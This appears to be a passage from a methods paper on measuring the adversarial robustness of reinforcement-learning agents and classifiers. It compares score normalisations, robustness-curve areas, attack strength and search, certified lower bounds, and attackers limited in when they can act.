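The same problem affects comparisons between ratios. Temporal smoothing raises SAC's area on LunarLander under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, which the paper describes as a relative recovery of about 27%. Adding 100 to every return would change that percentage but not the share of the lost return that smoothing restores, which is (0.752 − 0.590)/(1 − 0.590), or 40%.

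### Repairs and what they cost

Subtracting a random policy's return cancels the constant, but an evaluator still has to choose what to divide by. Suppose a random policy collects −200 on the task of agents N and P:

| Score | Agent N | Agent P | Better agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked return ÷ clean return | −2.00 | 0.50 | P |
| The same, with 100 added to every return | 0.73 | 0.67 | N |
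| Points above random ÷ the agent's own clean points above random | 0.86 | 0.75 | N |
| Points above random ÷ a fixed reference agent's points above random | 0.45 | 0.75 | P |
| Points lost to the attack | 30 | 100 | N |

The reference agent in the fourth row has a return of 200. The last three rows stay the same whatever constant the designer adds.

Dividing by the agent's clean return above random fails when the agent has hardly any skill. If the random return is −200, the clean return is −190 and the attacked return is −215, the score is −15/10, or −1.5. This repair could make matters worse for the LunarLander PPO agent because, if that agent really is close to random, subtracting the random return brings the denominator even closer to zero. An evaluator could exclude agents that don't beat the random policy by some minimum margin, but would then have to justify the margin and leave gaps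 in the table.

A fixed reference avoids small denominators, but everyone must use the same one. If each research group trains its own reference agent, a poor one inflates all of that group's scores. Published constants for each task would solve this, but somebody has to maintain them and keep them matched to one version of the reward function.

Points lost can be calculated without a reference, but they can't be averaged over tasks with different reward scales, and an agent with few points to lose gets a good score. The fixed reference seems most useful for choosing between N and P, since P earns 120 points more than N under attack.

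Small denominators distort results most when someone averages over tasks. Mohan and colleagues don't do this, but a reader looking for the best defence might. Under PGD, the average score over all six agents is 1.04 with Gaussian noise as the defence and 0.98 with no defence, so the noise appears to more than cancel the attack. Without the weak LunarLander PPO agent, the averages are 0.87 and 0.89, and the noise appears to do slight harm.

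### Scores of exactly 1.000

On Highway, the PPO agent scores 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, meaning its average return is unchanged to three decimal places. Feature squeezing lowers DQN's score to 0.911 under PGD, so the filters do alter the observations in this task. The PPO policy most likely chooses the same actions almost regardless of what it observes. A policy that always brakes, for example, would score 1.000 under any observation attack.

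Other causes could also produce an area of 1.000. The policy may use its observations but need a larger change in them before it picks a different action. The task may give the same reward for different actions. The code that connects the attack to this agent may also be faulty.

Simple checks can separate them:

1. Count the steps on which the attacked agent's action differs from the action it would have taken with the true observation. If it never does, the attack has not affected the policy.
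2. Replace the observations with random numbers. If the return still doesn't change, the policy ignores its observations or the task doesn't reward using them.
3. Raise the budget until the return falls. If it eventually does, the original range was too narrow to test the agent.

The third check also applies to the other Highway agents. Their areas without a defence lie between 0.969 and 1.004, and Mohan and colleagues conclude that Highway "remains largely robust to attacks". But the curves may not extend far enough to show where performance begins to fall, and stronger attacks might lower them.

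For Highway SAC with a temporal smoothing filter, the areas under the three attacks are 0.541, 0.530 and 0.547. Their similarity suggests that the filter causes nearly all of the loss and would do so without an attack. The areas for clean runs with each defence would settle this, but they are among the 66 that the paper leaves out.

### Failures that do not lower the average much

DQN's area of 0.793 on LunarLander under FGSM could describe an agent that always lands a little less efficiently or one that sometimes crashes. Suppose a good landing earns 270 points and a crash earns −100. An agent that earns 214 in every episode scores 0.793, and so does one that makes a good landing in 85% of episodes and crashes in the other 15%. The CVaR at 0.05 would be 214 for the first agent and −100 for the second. The episodes already run for the benchmark contain enough information to tell the two apart.

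Some failures barely affect the return. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* attacks a simulated driver in MetaDrive, which records safety violations as a separate cost. The clean return is 256.5, and the returns at three increasing attack budgets are 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7. A normalised area of these returns would be above 0.96, but the mean safety cost per episode rises from 0.01 without an attack to 7.73 at the smallest budget and 11.93 at the largest.

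Integrating the cost instead would reveal the failure, although the result could depend heavily on the range of budgets. In the same study's CarRun task, the cost is 1.88 at the smallest budget and 256.62 at the largest, so an evaluation that stopped at the smallest budget would show almost nothing wrong.

### How far the range extends

Agents L and M from the earlier example have average returns of 62.8 and 72.8 over budgets from 0 to 0.05. Ending the range earlier reverses their order:

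| Largest budget | Agent L, area ÷ range | Agent M, area ÷ range | Better agent by area | Better agent at the largest budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 97.8 | 79.8 | L | L |
| 0.025 | 85.6 | 78.1 | L | M |
| 0.05 | 62.8 | 72.8 | M | M |

With straight lines between the measured points, the curves cross at a budget of about 0.018, but the areas don't change order until the range extends to about 0.034. Up to that point, agent L's advantage at small budgets outweighs agent M's advantage at larger ones. If the largest budget is between those two values, L ranks higher by area even though an attacker who uses the whole budget would do more damage to L than to M.

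Results from Andam and colleagues show the same sensitivity in trained agents. They tested three methods on Walker2d with Robust SARSA attacks at several budgets:

| Budget | 0 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 410 | 107 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 542 | 476 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 1,936 | 910 |

The clean returns come from the paper's main results. Both sets of results give identical returns at 0.05, so they presumably describe the same agents. The paper doesn't compute areas, but the trapezoidal rule gives:

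| Calculation | SA-Reg | Radial | Advis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area ÷ range, 0 to 0.1 | 1,949 | 1,177 | 2,950 |
| Area ÷ range, 0.05 to 0.1 | 433 | 526 | 1,993 |
| Area ÷ range, 0 to 0.1, divided by own clean return | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

Advis ranks first in every row. SA-Reg beats Radial in the first row and loses to it in the other two, so a researcher could make either one rank higher by choosing the range or the reference value.

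SA-Reg's lead in the first row comes almost entirely from the interval between 0 and 0.05, where there are no measurements. If the curves never rise, SA-Reg's average could be anywhere from 531 to 3,368 and Radial's anywhere from 526 to 1,828, so the measurements don't determine which has the larger area.

HalfCheetah is a more extreme case. Radial has a higher return than SA-Reg at all three attacked budgets (0.05, 0.075 and 0.15), but SA-Reg has a slightly larger area from 0 to 0.15 (4,054 against 4,037). This is because SA-Reg has a higher clean return, and the area includes the region under a straight line from that return to the return at 0.05.

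How much weight small budgets should get depends on the expected attacker. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that real attacks are often weaker than the worst case, partly because an attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors. Their argument supports including small budgets, but it doesn't justify a ranking that depends on one unmeasured interval.

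### Curves that cross

The CIFAR-10 classifiers that Risse and colleagues tested change rank between attack budgets of 1/255 and 8/255. Researchers routinely use budgets in this range for these images, so the reversals are not limited to extreme attacks.

Two classifiers can swap ranks between any two separate, finite sets of budgets. The proof constructs both the classifiers and the data. The data are points on a line, and each classifier is a single threshold. A classifier starts to get a point wrong when the budget reaches the distance from that point to its threshold. Placing groups of points at suitable distances makes the two classifiers lose accuracy alternately as the budget grows.

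For the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the construction requires nine equally weighted points and gives these numbers of errors:

| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Classifier 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The area under the curve also depends on the choice of grid. On the grid 0, 1, 3, the trapezoidal rule gives an average of 1.5 errors for classifier 1 and 0.67 for classifier 2. On the grid 0, 2, 4, it gives 1.25 and 2. The true averages from 0 to 4 are close, at about 1.63 and 1.5, but classifier 2 looks clearly better on the first grid and classifier 1 looks clearly better on the second.

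The theorem shows what is possible when one can choose both the data and the classifiers, so it doesn't establish that the ranking on a given task can be reversed at will. A finer grid would also correct the areas in this example.

Risse and colleagues recommend showing whole curves, and their argument applies to areas even when the grid is fine enough. An area is a reasonable summary alongside the curve but a poor substitute for it. When two curves cross, the better classifier depends on the budget, and the area hides this by averaging over budgets with one set of weights. If the curves don't cross, one classifier is better at every budget, and the area adds only the size of its lead.

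Curves can also reveal training that targets one budget. Risse and colleagues found that classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing images lose accuracy at a different rate beyond a budget of about 0.1, the budget used in their training. The researchers suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond that distance. The area under the curve would obscure this change in rate, and a curve that ended at 0.1 would not show it.

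#### Agents trained for one budget

Schott and colleagues observed a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. They started from one SAC agent for HalfCheetah and trained copies of it further under observation attacks, with three training runs per setting. Some copies faced attacks of constant size, others faced attacks with sizes drawn uniformly from a range, and a third group faced the reward-preserving attacks that the paper introduces, which adapt their size to the situation. The researchers then tested the agents at ℓ₂ budgets from 0 to 0.2.

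Agents trained against attacks of one constant size did best near that size and much less well against considerably weaker or stronger attacks. The curves of agents trained at different sizes therefore cross, and which agent has the largest area depends largely on the range of attack sizes tested. Someone who knows that range in advance can train an agent to do well on it.

The agents trained on uniformly drawn sizes were robust over a wider range, and their training gave every budget equal weight, as the area does. In the main test, however, the best reward-preserving agent had a larger area than they did, because its return was higher at every budget, including zero. With other attack methods, agents trained for a particular size sometimes did slightly better than the reward-preserving agent at that size, but did worse without an attack or under stronger ones.

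#### Curves that stay apart

In some comparisons, the curves don't cross. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tests agents that navigate to their goals on a shared grid, and plots success rate against the budget for FGSM, PGD and random sensor noise. Two versions with adversarial training, one of which also uses smoothing, stay above the ordinary PPO agents throughout, so both would rank higher however the budgets were weighted. The two robust versions perform about equally well, so small differences between their areas would mean little.

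Liu and colleagues compared their method with PA-ATLA and WocaR under random perturbations of increasing size. Their method keeps several policies and learns from the returns of earlier episodes which one to use. It was slightly ahead at small budgets on most of the four MuJoCo tasks and clearly ahead on Walker2d, and its return fell more slowly as the budget grew. On Hopper, all three methods had nearly the same return at large budgets, so that part of the range doesn't help distinguish them.

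If an agent learns during the test, the curve depends on how long the agent has had to adapt. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with fixed attackers, identifying the best policy took up to 800 episodes. With 120 episodes per budget, as in the RoAd-RL benchmark, the curve could mostly show returns from before the agent had adapted. The result would also depend on whether the agent starts afresh at each budget or keeps what it learned at the previous one. The area is reproducible only if the evaluator fixes and reports the number of adaptation episodes.

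### Budgets that no policy could withstand

A large enough budget can make a task impossible. In the narrow-bridge example of Schott and colleagues, an agent with another route can learn to avoid the bridge, but even unlimited training doesn't help an agent that has to cross it. A low return at such a budget doesn't measure the agent's quality.

For classifiers, the distance between images of different classes limits how large an attack budget can reasonably be. Risse and colleagues found that, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the closest pair is 0.88 apart in the ℓ∞ norm for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for the digits but too large for the traffic signs, where an attacker could turn one sign into another. For CIFAR-10, they conclude that every classifier must trade accuracy for robustness once the budget reaches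 about 0.25. But the conflict already starts at half the distance between two images of different classes, because an attacker can then move both to the same midpoint.

The same reasoning applies to observations. Suppose a robot has to turn left when its position is 0.40 and right when it is 0.50. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can report 0.45 in both cases, and a policy that looks only at the current reading can't choose correctly in both. A policy that remembers earlier readings might still choose correctly.

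Including budgets at which no policy can do well makes agents look more alike. Suppose no policy can collect more than 10 at budgets between 0.05 and 0.1, and agents L and M both collect exactly 10 there. Their averages over the range from 0 to 0.1 are 36.4 and 41.4. The same agents now look much less robust, and M's lead has fallen from 10 points to 5.

To find out whether a budget is impossible, an evaluator can train a new agent against attacks of that size. If the new agent does well, the budget is survivable, but failure doesn't prove that it is impossible. Schott and colleagues point out that overly strong attacks can deprive an agent of the rewards it needs to learn, so training can fail even when a good policy exists.

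Another option is to measure how far an agent's return falls below the best return of any known agent at each budget. This resembles the regret that Liu and colleagues use, which compares an agent with the best single policy in hindsight against the same attackers. If L and M are the only known agents, L falls short by 15 points at a budget of 0.025 and by 40 at 0.05, while M falls short by 16 to 20 at the three smallest budgets. The areas under these shortfalls, not divided by the range of budgets, are 0.8 for L and 0.3 for M. Extending the range into budgets where every agent collects 10 doesn't change these areas, because the shortfalls there are zero. However, the scores depend on which other agents are known, and all of them would need recalculating if a new agent beat the best return at any budget.

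## How far do these numbers depend on the strength of the attack?

The strongest attack within the budget may do more damage than any attack an evaluator runs. Every score measured under attack is therefore, apart from sampling error, an upper bound on the agent's score under the strongest attack. A weak attack inflates both the tail measures and the area under the robustness curve.

Let J(ν) be the agent's expected return against attacker ν. The worst-case return at budget ε is the minimum of J(ν) over all attackers that the budget permits. An evaluator tests only some of these attackers, so the lowest return among them is an upper bound on the worst-case return. CVaR over the tested attackers is at least as high as that lowest return, so it is also an upper bound. These bounds hold at every budget, so the area under the measured curve is at least as large as the area under the worst-case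 curve.

The error can be large. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, the 2021 paper that introduced Radial, used the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which pushes the agent's action as far as possible from the one it would otherwise take. Andam and colleagues later ran learned attackers at the same budgets against agents trained with the same two methods:

| Task and method | Clean, 2021 | MAD, 2021 | Clean, 2026 | Strongest learned attacker, 2026 |
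| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, SA-PPO / SA-Reg | 3,585 | 3,165 | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Hopper, Radial | 3,738 | 3,252 | 3,487 | 859 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO / SA-Reg | 4,175 | 4,173 | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| HalfCheetah, Radial | 4,724 | 4,009 | 4,054 | 4,028 |

The agents were trained separately for each paper, so training may explain part of the difference. But on Hopper, the two papers' SA agents have almost the same clean return, and under attack the later paper's agent earns about a third as much as the earlier paper's. On HalfCheetah, the weak and strong attacks give similar results, so no fixed correction factor could turn a MAD score into a worst-case score.

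Which attacker is strongest also depends on the measure. Suppose one attacker lowers the return of every episode from 100 to 60, while another lowers one episode in ten to 0 and leaves the rest at 100. The mean returns are 60 and 90, so the first attacker looks stronger, but the CVaRs over episodes at α = 0.10 are 60 and 0. An evaluator who picks the attacker with the lowest mean and then computes CVaR would report 60 and miss the 0. Computing CVaR under every tested attacker avoids this mistake, but SA-RL, PA-AD and Robust SARSA are all designed to lower the expected return rather than to cause rare, severe failures.

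### Signs of a weak attack

In the RoAd-RL benchmark, FGSM lowered the undefended DQN agent's normalised area on LunarLander further than PGD did (0.793 against 0.848), even though PGD takes several steps where FGSM takes one and should usually be the stronger attack. The cause could be a bug or a badly chosen step size. It could also be the attacks' shared objective, because both try to change the current action, and the change that PGD finds may happen to reduce the return less. In each case, a stronger attack probably exists.

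Andam and colleagues found a similar reversal while computing the SA-Reg penalty, which requires a search for the observation that changes the policy's action distribution most. Power iteration found a larger change in one iteration than stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a gradient search with added noise, found in ten. The gradient is zero at the true observation, where the search starts, so SGLD needs the noise to move away from that point. The original SA-Reg code scaled the noise incorrectly, and later codebases inherited the error. MAD attacks search for the same kind of change and can use the same solver, so a search that barely leaves its starting point would make an agent look more robust than it is.

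A return that rises with the attack budget is another sign of a weak attack. In CoinRun, a platform game, a Radial agent's score on its training levels rose from 7.12 without an attack to 7.34 under PGD at ε = 5/255. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* attributes such rises to the weakness of PGD, which is designed only to change the agent's action and may push the agent onto a better path. The standard errors are about 0.14, so this rise could be noise.

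An attack that shows none of these signs can still be far from the best. The same paper cites a study in which more advanced attacks broke 13 published defences for image classifiers.

### Searching for the strongest attacker

Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 learned attackers against each agent. They count 30 to about 200 in typical earlier studies, many of which don't report which settings they searched.

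To find out whether the strongest attacks on one agent also work on others, the researchers ran 432 PA-AD configurations against six differently trained agents. They listed the strongest 5% for each agent, about 22 configurations, and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two unrelated lists of 22 would share about one configuration, for a similarity of about 0.03. The researchers found little overlap between the agents' lists and concluded that evaluators have to tune attacks against each agent separately. An evaluator who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses it on the others will tend to overestimate how robust the others are.

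Low overlap doesn't show how much less damage an attacker does to an agent it wasn't chosen for, though. If 100 configurations were about equally strong against every agent, chance would decide which 22 made each list, and the lists would still differ. Running each agent's strongest attackers against the other agents and comparing the returns would measure the difference in damage.

The choice of attack method can matter even more than the settings. These are the lowest returns of two agents on Walker2d under each method:

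| Agent | Clean | 600 SA-RL attackers | 1,296 PA-AD attackers | 432 Robust SARSA attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 3,190 |

A study that used only SA-RL would report that PA-ATLA keeps 81% of its return and beats Advis by more than 2,500 points. Under Robust SARSA, PA-ATLA keeps only 28% and loses to Advis by almost 1,600 points. Adding hundreds of SA-RL attackers did not make up for leaving out Robust SARSA.

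#### Grid search and random search

Andam and colleagues compared grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values for each setting, with random search, which draws the values at random. They trained Robust SARSA attackers against PA-ATLA agents, using 144 configurations for the grid and 7, 14, 28 and 56 for the random searches. None of the random searches found a stronger attack than the grid, although the larger ones came closer.

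This doesn't show that a grid is the better use of computing time, because the grid tried more configurations than all four random searches together. If each of the 249 configurations had been equally likely to be the strongest, the grid would have included the strongest one 58% of the time (144/249). A fairer test would give both methods the same number of configurations. The researchers also prefer a grid because anyone can repeat it exactly.

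#### The computing cost

The 8,292 CPU-hours per task come to nearly 1,400 per agent. Most of the attackers are policies that need as much training as the agent, two million steps each. Including the shorter runs for Robust SARSA, the attackers for a single agent took about 4.2 billion training steps, some 2,000 times as many as the agent. The CPU-hours don't include the tests used to choose each method's hyperparameters.

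### Five ways to attack a world model

Gradient attacks need less computing time than learned ones, but an evaluator has to decide what the gradient should increase or decrease. In the ARB4WM benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared five such objectives on agents with a world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will develop. An attack can:

- push the agent's action distribution away from the clean one (policy divergence)
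- make its actions more random (policy entropy)
- lower its own estimate of future reward (value suppression)
- push its internal state away from the clean one (latent drift)
- make the observation conflict with the model's prediction (dynamics consistency)

The experiments covered four agents (Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro) on ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Every objective had a one-step and a ten-step version, and the results are averages over 20 evaluation runs.

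The strongest attack objective varied across the 80 combinations of agent and task. Value suppression produced the lowest normalised area in 32, policy entropy in 28, policy divergence in 12, and the other two objectives in 4 each. An evaluator who used only value suppression would have missed the strongest objective in 60% of cases.

The benchmark's summary score for each agent is higher than its score under attack because the average includes a sixth condition, random noise. The table separates the two for a pair of agents:

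| Benchmark and agent | Random noise | Published average | Average without noise | Strongest objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaWorld, R2-Dreamer | 0.873 | 0.612 | 0.560 | 0.468 |
| MetaWorld, Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.930 | 0.590 | 0.522 | 0.427 |
| Control Suite, R2-Dreamer | 0.819 | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.350 |
| Control Suite, Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.334 | 0.304 |

For Dreamer-InfoNCE on the Control Suite, the published average is a third higher than the score under the strongest objective, 0.304. Even that score is too high for a worst case, because it averages the one-step and ten-step versions and uses the same objective for all ten tasks. Choosing the strongest attack for each task would lower it.

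On MetaWorld, Dreamer-InfoNCE does better than R2-Dreamer under noise and worse under the attacks. Removing the noise doesn't change which agent ranks higher, but testing with noise alone would. Random errors are therefore a poor substitute for deliberate ones, even if the evaluator only wants a ranking.

#### Attacks that account for a defence

Zhang and colleagues also put filters between the camera and the agent. They measured recovery, the share of the lost return that a filter restores. If an attack lowers the return from 100 to 20 and a filter raises it to 60, the recovery is 0.5. If the attacker then adapts to the filter and the return drops to 30, the recovery falls to 0.125.

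In the benchmark, an adaptive attacker computes its gradients through the filter, using an approximation where necessary. On eight tasks, JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most performance against attackers that ignored them, but lost much of that benefit against adaptive ones. Gaussian noise lost less, but it had recovered little to begin with and sometimes reduced performance. A small difference between results under the two kinds of attack therefore doesn't show that a defence is good. The area under the robustness curve, when measured with a non-adaptive attack, shows how well the filter works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

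### Take the worst attacker at every budget

The best attacker at a small budget may not be the best at a large one. An evaluator who computes an area for each attacker and reports the smallest assumes that the opponent has to use the same attacker at every budget. Choosing the worst attacker at each budget first removes this assumption:

∫ min_j R_j(ε) dε ≤ min_j ∫ R_j(ε) dε,

where R_j(ε) is the mean return under attacker j. The inequality holds because the curve on the left is never above any single attacker's curve.

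Suppose agent S faces two attackers, X and Y, on the same grid of budgets as before. Agent T has the same returns against both.

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | Area ÷ range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent S, attacker X | 100 | 80 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 59.5 |
| Agent S, attacker Y | 100 | 98 | 95 | 60 | 10 | 60.3 |
| Agent S, worst at each budget | 100 | 80 | 60 | 55 | 10 | 49.5 |
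| Agent T, either attacker | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 44 | 55.0 |

Agent S's smallest single-attacker area is 59.5, higher than agent T's 55.0. If the evaluator instead uses the worst attacker at each budget, agent S's area falls to 49.5 and agent T ranks first. Similarly, computing CVaR over attackers at each budget and then integrating gives an area no larger than the CVaR of the single-attacker areas, so an evaluator should compute CVaR before integrating. The evaluator should also rerun the chosen attackers on fresh episodes, because the minimum of several noisy averages tends to be too low.

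*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for image classifiers. For each image, it takes the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack in its pool, and it calls the resulting curve the attack frontier. One search per image gives the whole curve, because an image that fails at a budget of 0.02 also fails at every larger budget. For an agent, the damage accumulates over an episode and comes in degrees, so the evaluator needs a separate search at each budget.

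Choosing the worst attack separately for each image is fair, since an opponent could run them all and keep whichever succeeds, but doing the same for each episode can be unfair. Suppose two attackers each leave an agent with a return of 0 or 100, with equal probability. Both have a mean of 50, but if we pair independent episodes, one from each attacker, and keep the lower return from each pair, the average is 25. An opponent could achieve that only by knowing in advance which attacker would be lucky. For agents, we should therefore take the lowest of the attacks' mean returns, unless the environment and policy are deterministic and the opponent knows the starting state.

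#### How much does more searching help?

Scionis and colleagues measured how close a limited search comes to the frontier of their full pool, where 100% means the two curves coincide. They used 17 classifiers to choose combinations of attacks and 13 others to test them. Increasing the number of queries per image from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average from 97.8% to 98.9% for ℓ₁ perturbations and from 99.3% to 99.6% for ℓ∞.

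These figures measure the distance to the best attacks in the pool, which may not be the best possible attacks. Every attack in the pool relies on gradients, so the researchers warn that the pool can't properly test defences that obscure them. Still, the combinations worked almost equally well on classifiers that weren't used to choose them. This is compatible with the finding that the best PA-AD settings differ between agents, because a varied set of attacks can transfer even if no single best configuration does. A small, varied set of learned attackers might save much of the computation that a full grid requires.

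A short search can also rule out a weak candidate, because more searching can only lower a curve. If one classifier's curve after 4,000 queries is already below a second classifier's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the first can't reverse the result, though a longer search against the second could still lower its curve. The same shortcut should work for agents if the gap is clearly larger than the noise between episodes.

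### Lower bounds that need no attacker

Attacks bound the worst-case return from above. Certified output bounds can bound it from below, without any search for an attacker. They limit how far a network's outputs can move when its input changes by at most ε. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works as follows:

1. Replace each number x in the observation with the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
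2. Compute the lowest and highest values that each unit in the first layer could take, then do the same for every later layer.
3. Rule out any action whose highest possible score is below another action's lowest possible score.

Suppose the score for "left" must lie between 4 and 6, the score for "right" between 5 and 8, and the score for "stay" between 1 and 3. No permitted attack can make the agent stay, because "stay" scores at most 3 and "right" scores at least 5. An attack might make it go left, because the ranges for "left" and "right" overlap.

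*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* uses these bounds to calculate the Absolute Worst-Case Reward (AWC) for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. The AWC is the lowest total reward over all sequences of actions that the bounds do not rule out. If the policy and environment are deterministic, no attack within the budget can push the return below the AWC. But if two actions remain possible at each of 80 steps, there are 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, sequences to check.

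The Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) follows only one sequence of actions, taking at each step the remaining action that the agent rates lowest. In a small test on the opening of the Atari game Freeway, GWC agreed with AWC in every episode at three budgets. At two others, it agreed in 37 of 40 episodes and was too high in the other three.

GWC is an approximation with no guarantee, and it can be too high because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the worst outcome. Suppose an agent values a road at 50 and a bridge at 80, and the bounds rule out neither. On the bridge, the attacker can make the agent fall, for a return of 0. GWC follows only the road, because its value is lower, and gives 50, while AWC covers both and gives 0.

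#### How loose the bounds are

Interval bounds can allow outputs that no real observation produces. Suppose two units in a network each copy an input x, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always zero, but interval propagation treats the two copies as independent. If x can vary from 0.3 to 0.5, it gives an output between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors can build up from layer to layer.

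For many agents, this leaves a large gap between the greedy score and the return under an actual attack. These are results for Atari agents at ε = 1/255, averaged over 20 runs:

| Game and agent | Clean | PGD | GWC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, ordinary A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, ordinary A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, Radial-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

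In Pong, the A3C agent gets the best possible score under the PGD attack and the worst possible score according to the bounds, so its true worst case could be any possible score. PGD may have missed a much more damaging attack, or the bounds may have allowed actions that no attack can cause.

The Radial-DQN agent's two scores agree to within sampling error. Its training used interval bounds, which tends to produce a network with tight bounds. GWC is therefore informative for Radial agents but can mislead when comparing them with others. SA-DQN's GWC of 0 could reflect loose bounds, since it does as well as Radial-DQN under PGD at this budget. At ε = 3/255, though, PGD reduces SA-DQN to 20,170 and Radial-DQN only to 39,560, so some of Radial-DQN's advantage is real.

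A related score, the action certification rate, is the share of steps at which the bounds prove that the agent's action can't change. It is a less direct guide to the return, because one changed action at a critical moment can reduce the return more than many changes elsewhere. In Pong, SA-DQN has a rate of 1.000 and Radial-DQN 0.894, yet both have a GWC of 21.

### Are real attackers this strong?

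Liu and colleagues expect attacks to be weaker in practice, partly because of protected sensors and partly because the best attack is hard to learn, especially for an opponent with limited computing power or inefficient algorithms. If so, an imperfect attack might describe real opponents better than a theoretical optimum.

Robustness scores cover only attacks that someone has already found. An opponent may have more time than the evaluator and can use methods that appear after the test. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack about 3% more effective than the earlier reward-based baseline. The attack coordinates perturbations over time and, once trained, produces each one in a single pass through a network. A 3% gain wouldn't overturn many rankings, but it means older scores are slightly too high.

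Opponents may not need access to the agent's network either. To attack agents they couldn't inspect, He and colleagues trained a substitute agent and prepared the attack on it. In ARB4WM, Zhang and colleagues transferred perturbations between agents on one task, Reacher Easy. Perturbations made for Dreamer-InfoNCE left the other three agents with normalised areas of about 0.24. Those made for Dreamer were weaker and left about 0.45.

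A restriction on when the attacker can act makes a larger difference. The same benchmark attacked only some of the camera frames on four Control Suite tasks. These are R2-Dreamer's normalised areas under value suppression, the strongest of the five objectives against it in each case:

| Frames attacked | All | First half | Second half | Every 2nd | Every 4th | Every 6th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
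| Normalised area | 0.442 | 0.678 | 0.737 | 0.678 | 0.890 | 0.940 |

Attacking every fourth frame did about as much damage as adding random noise to every frame, which gave a score of 0.912. If an opponent can reach only a quarter of the frames, the score for a full attack greatly understates the agent's robustness.

A weak attack on every frame is still a poor model of such an opponent, because the result depends on how the search happened to fail. A better test would set the restriction explicitly and search for the strongest attack that obeys it. Even the 0.890 is only an upper bound for an opponent limited to a quarter of the frames, because that opponent could attack at the moments that matter most instead of at regular intervals.
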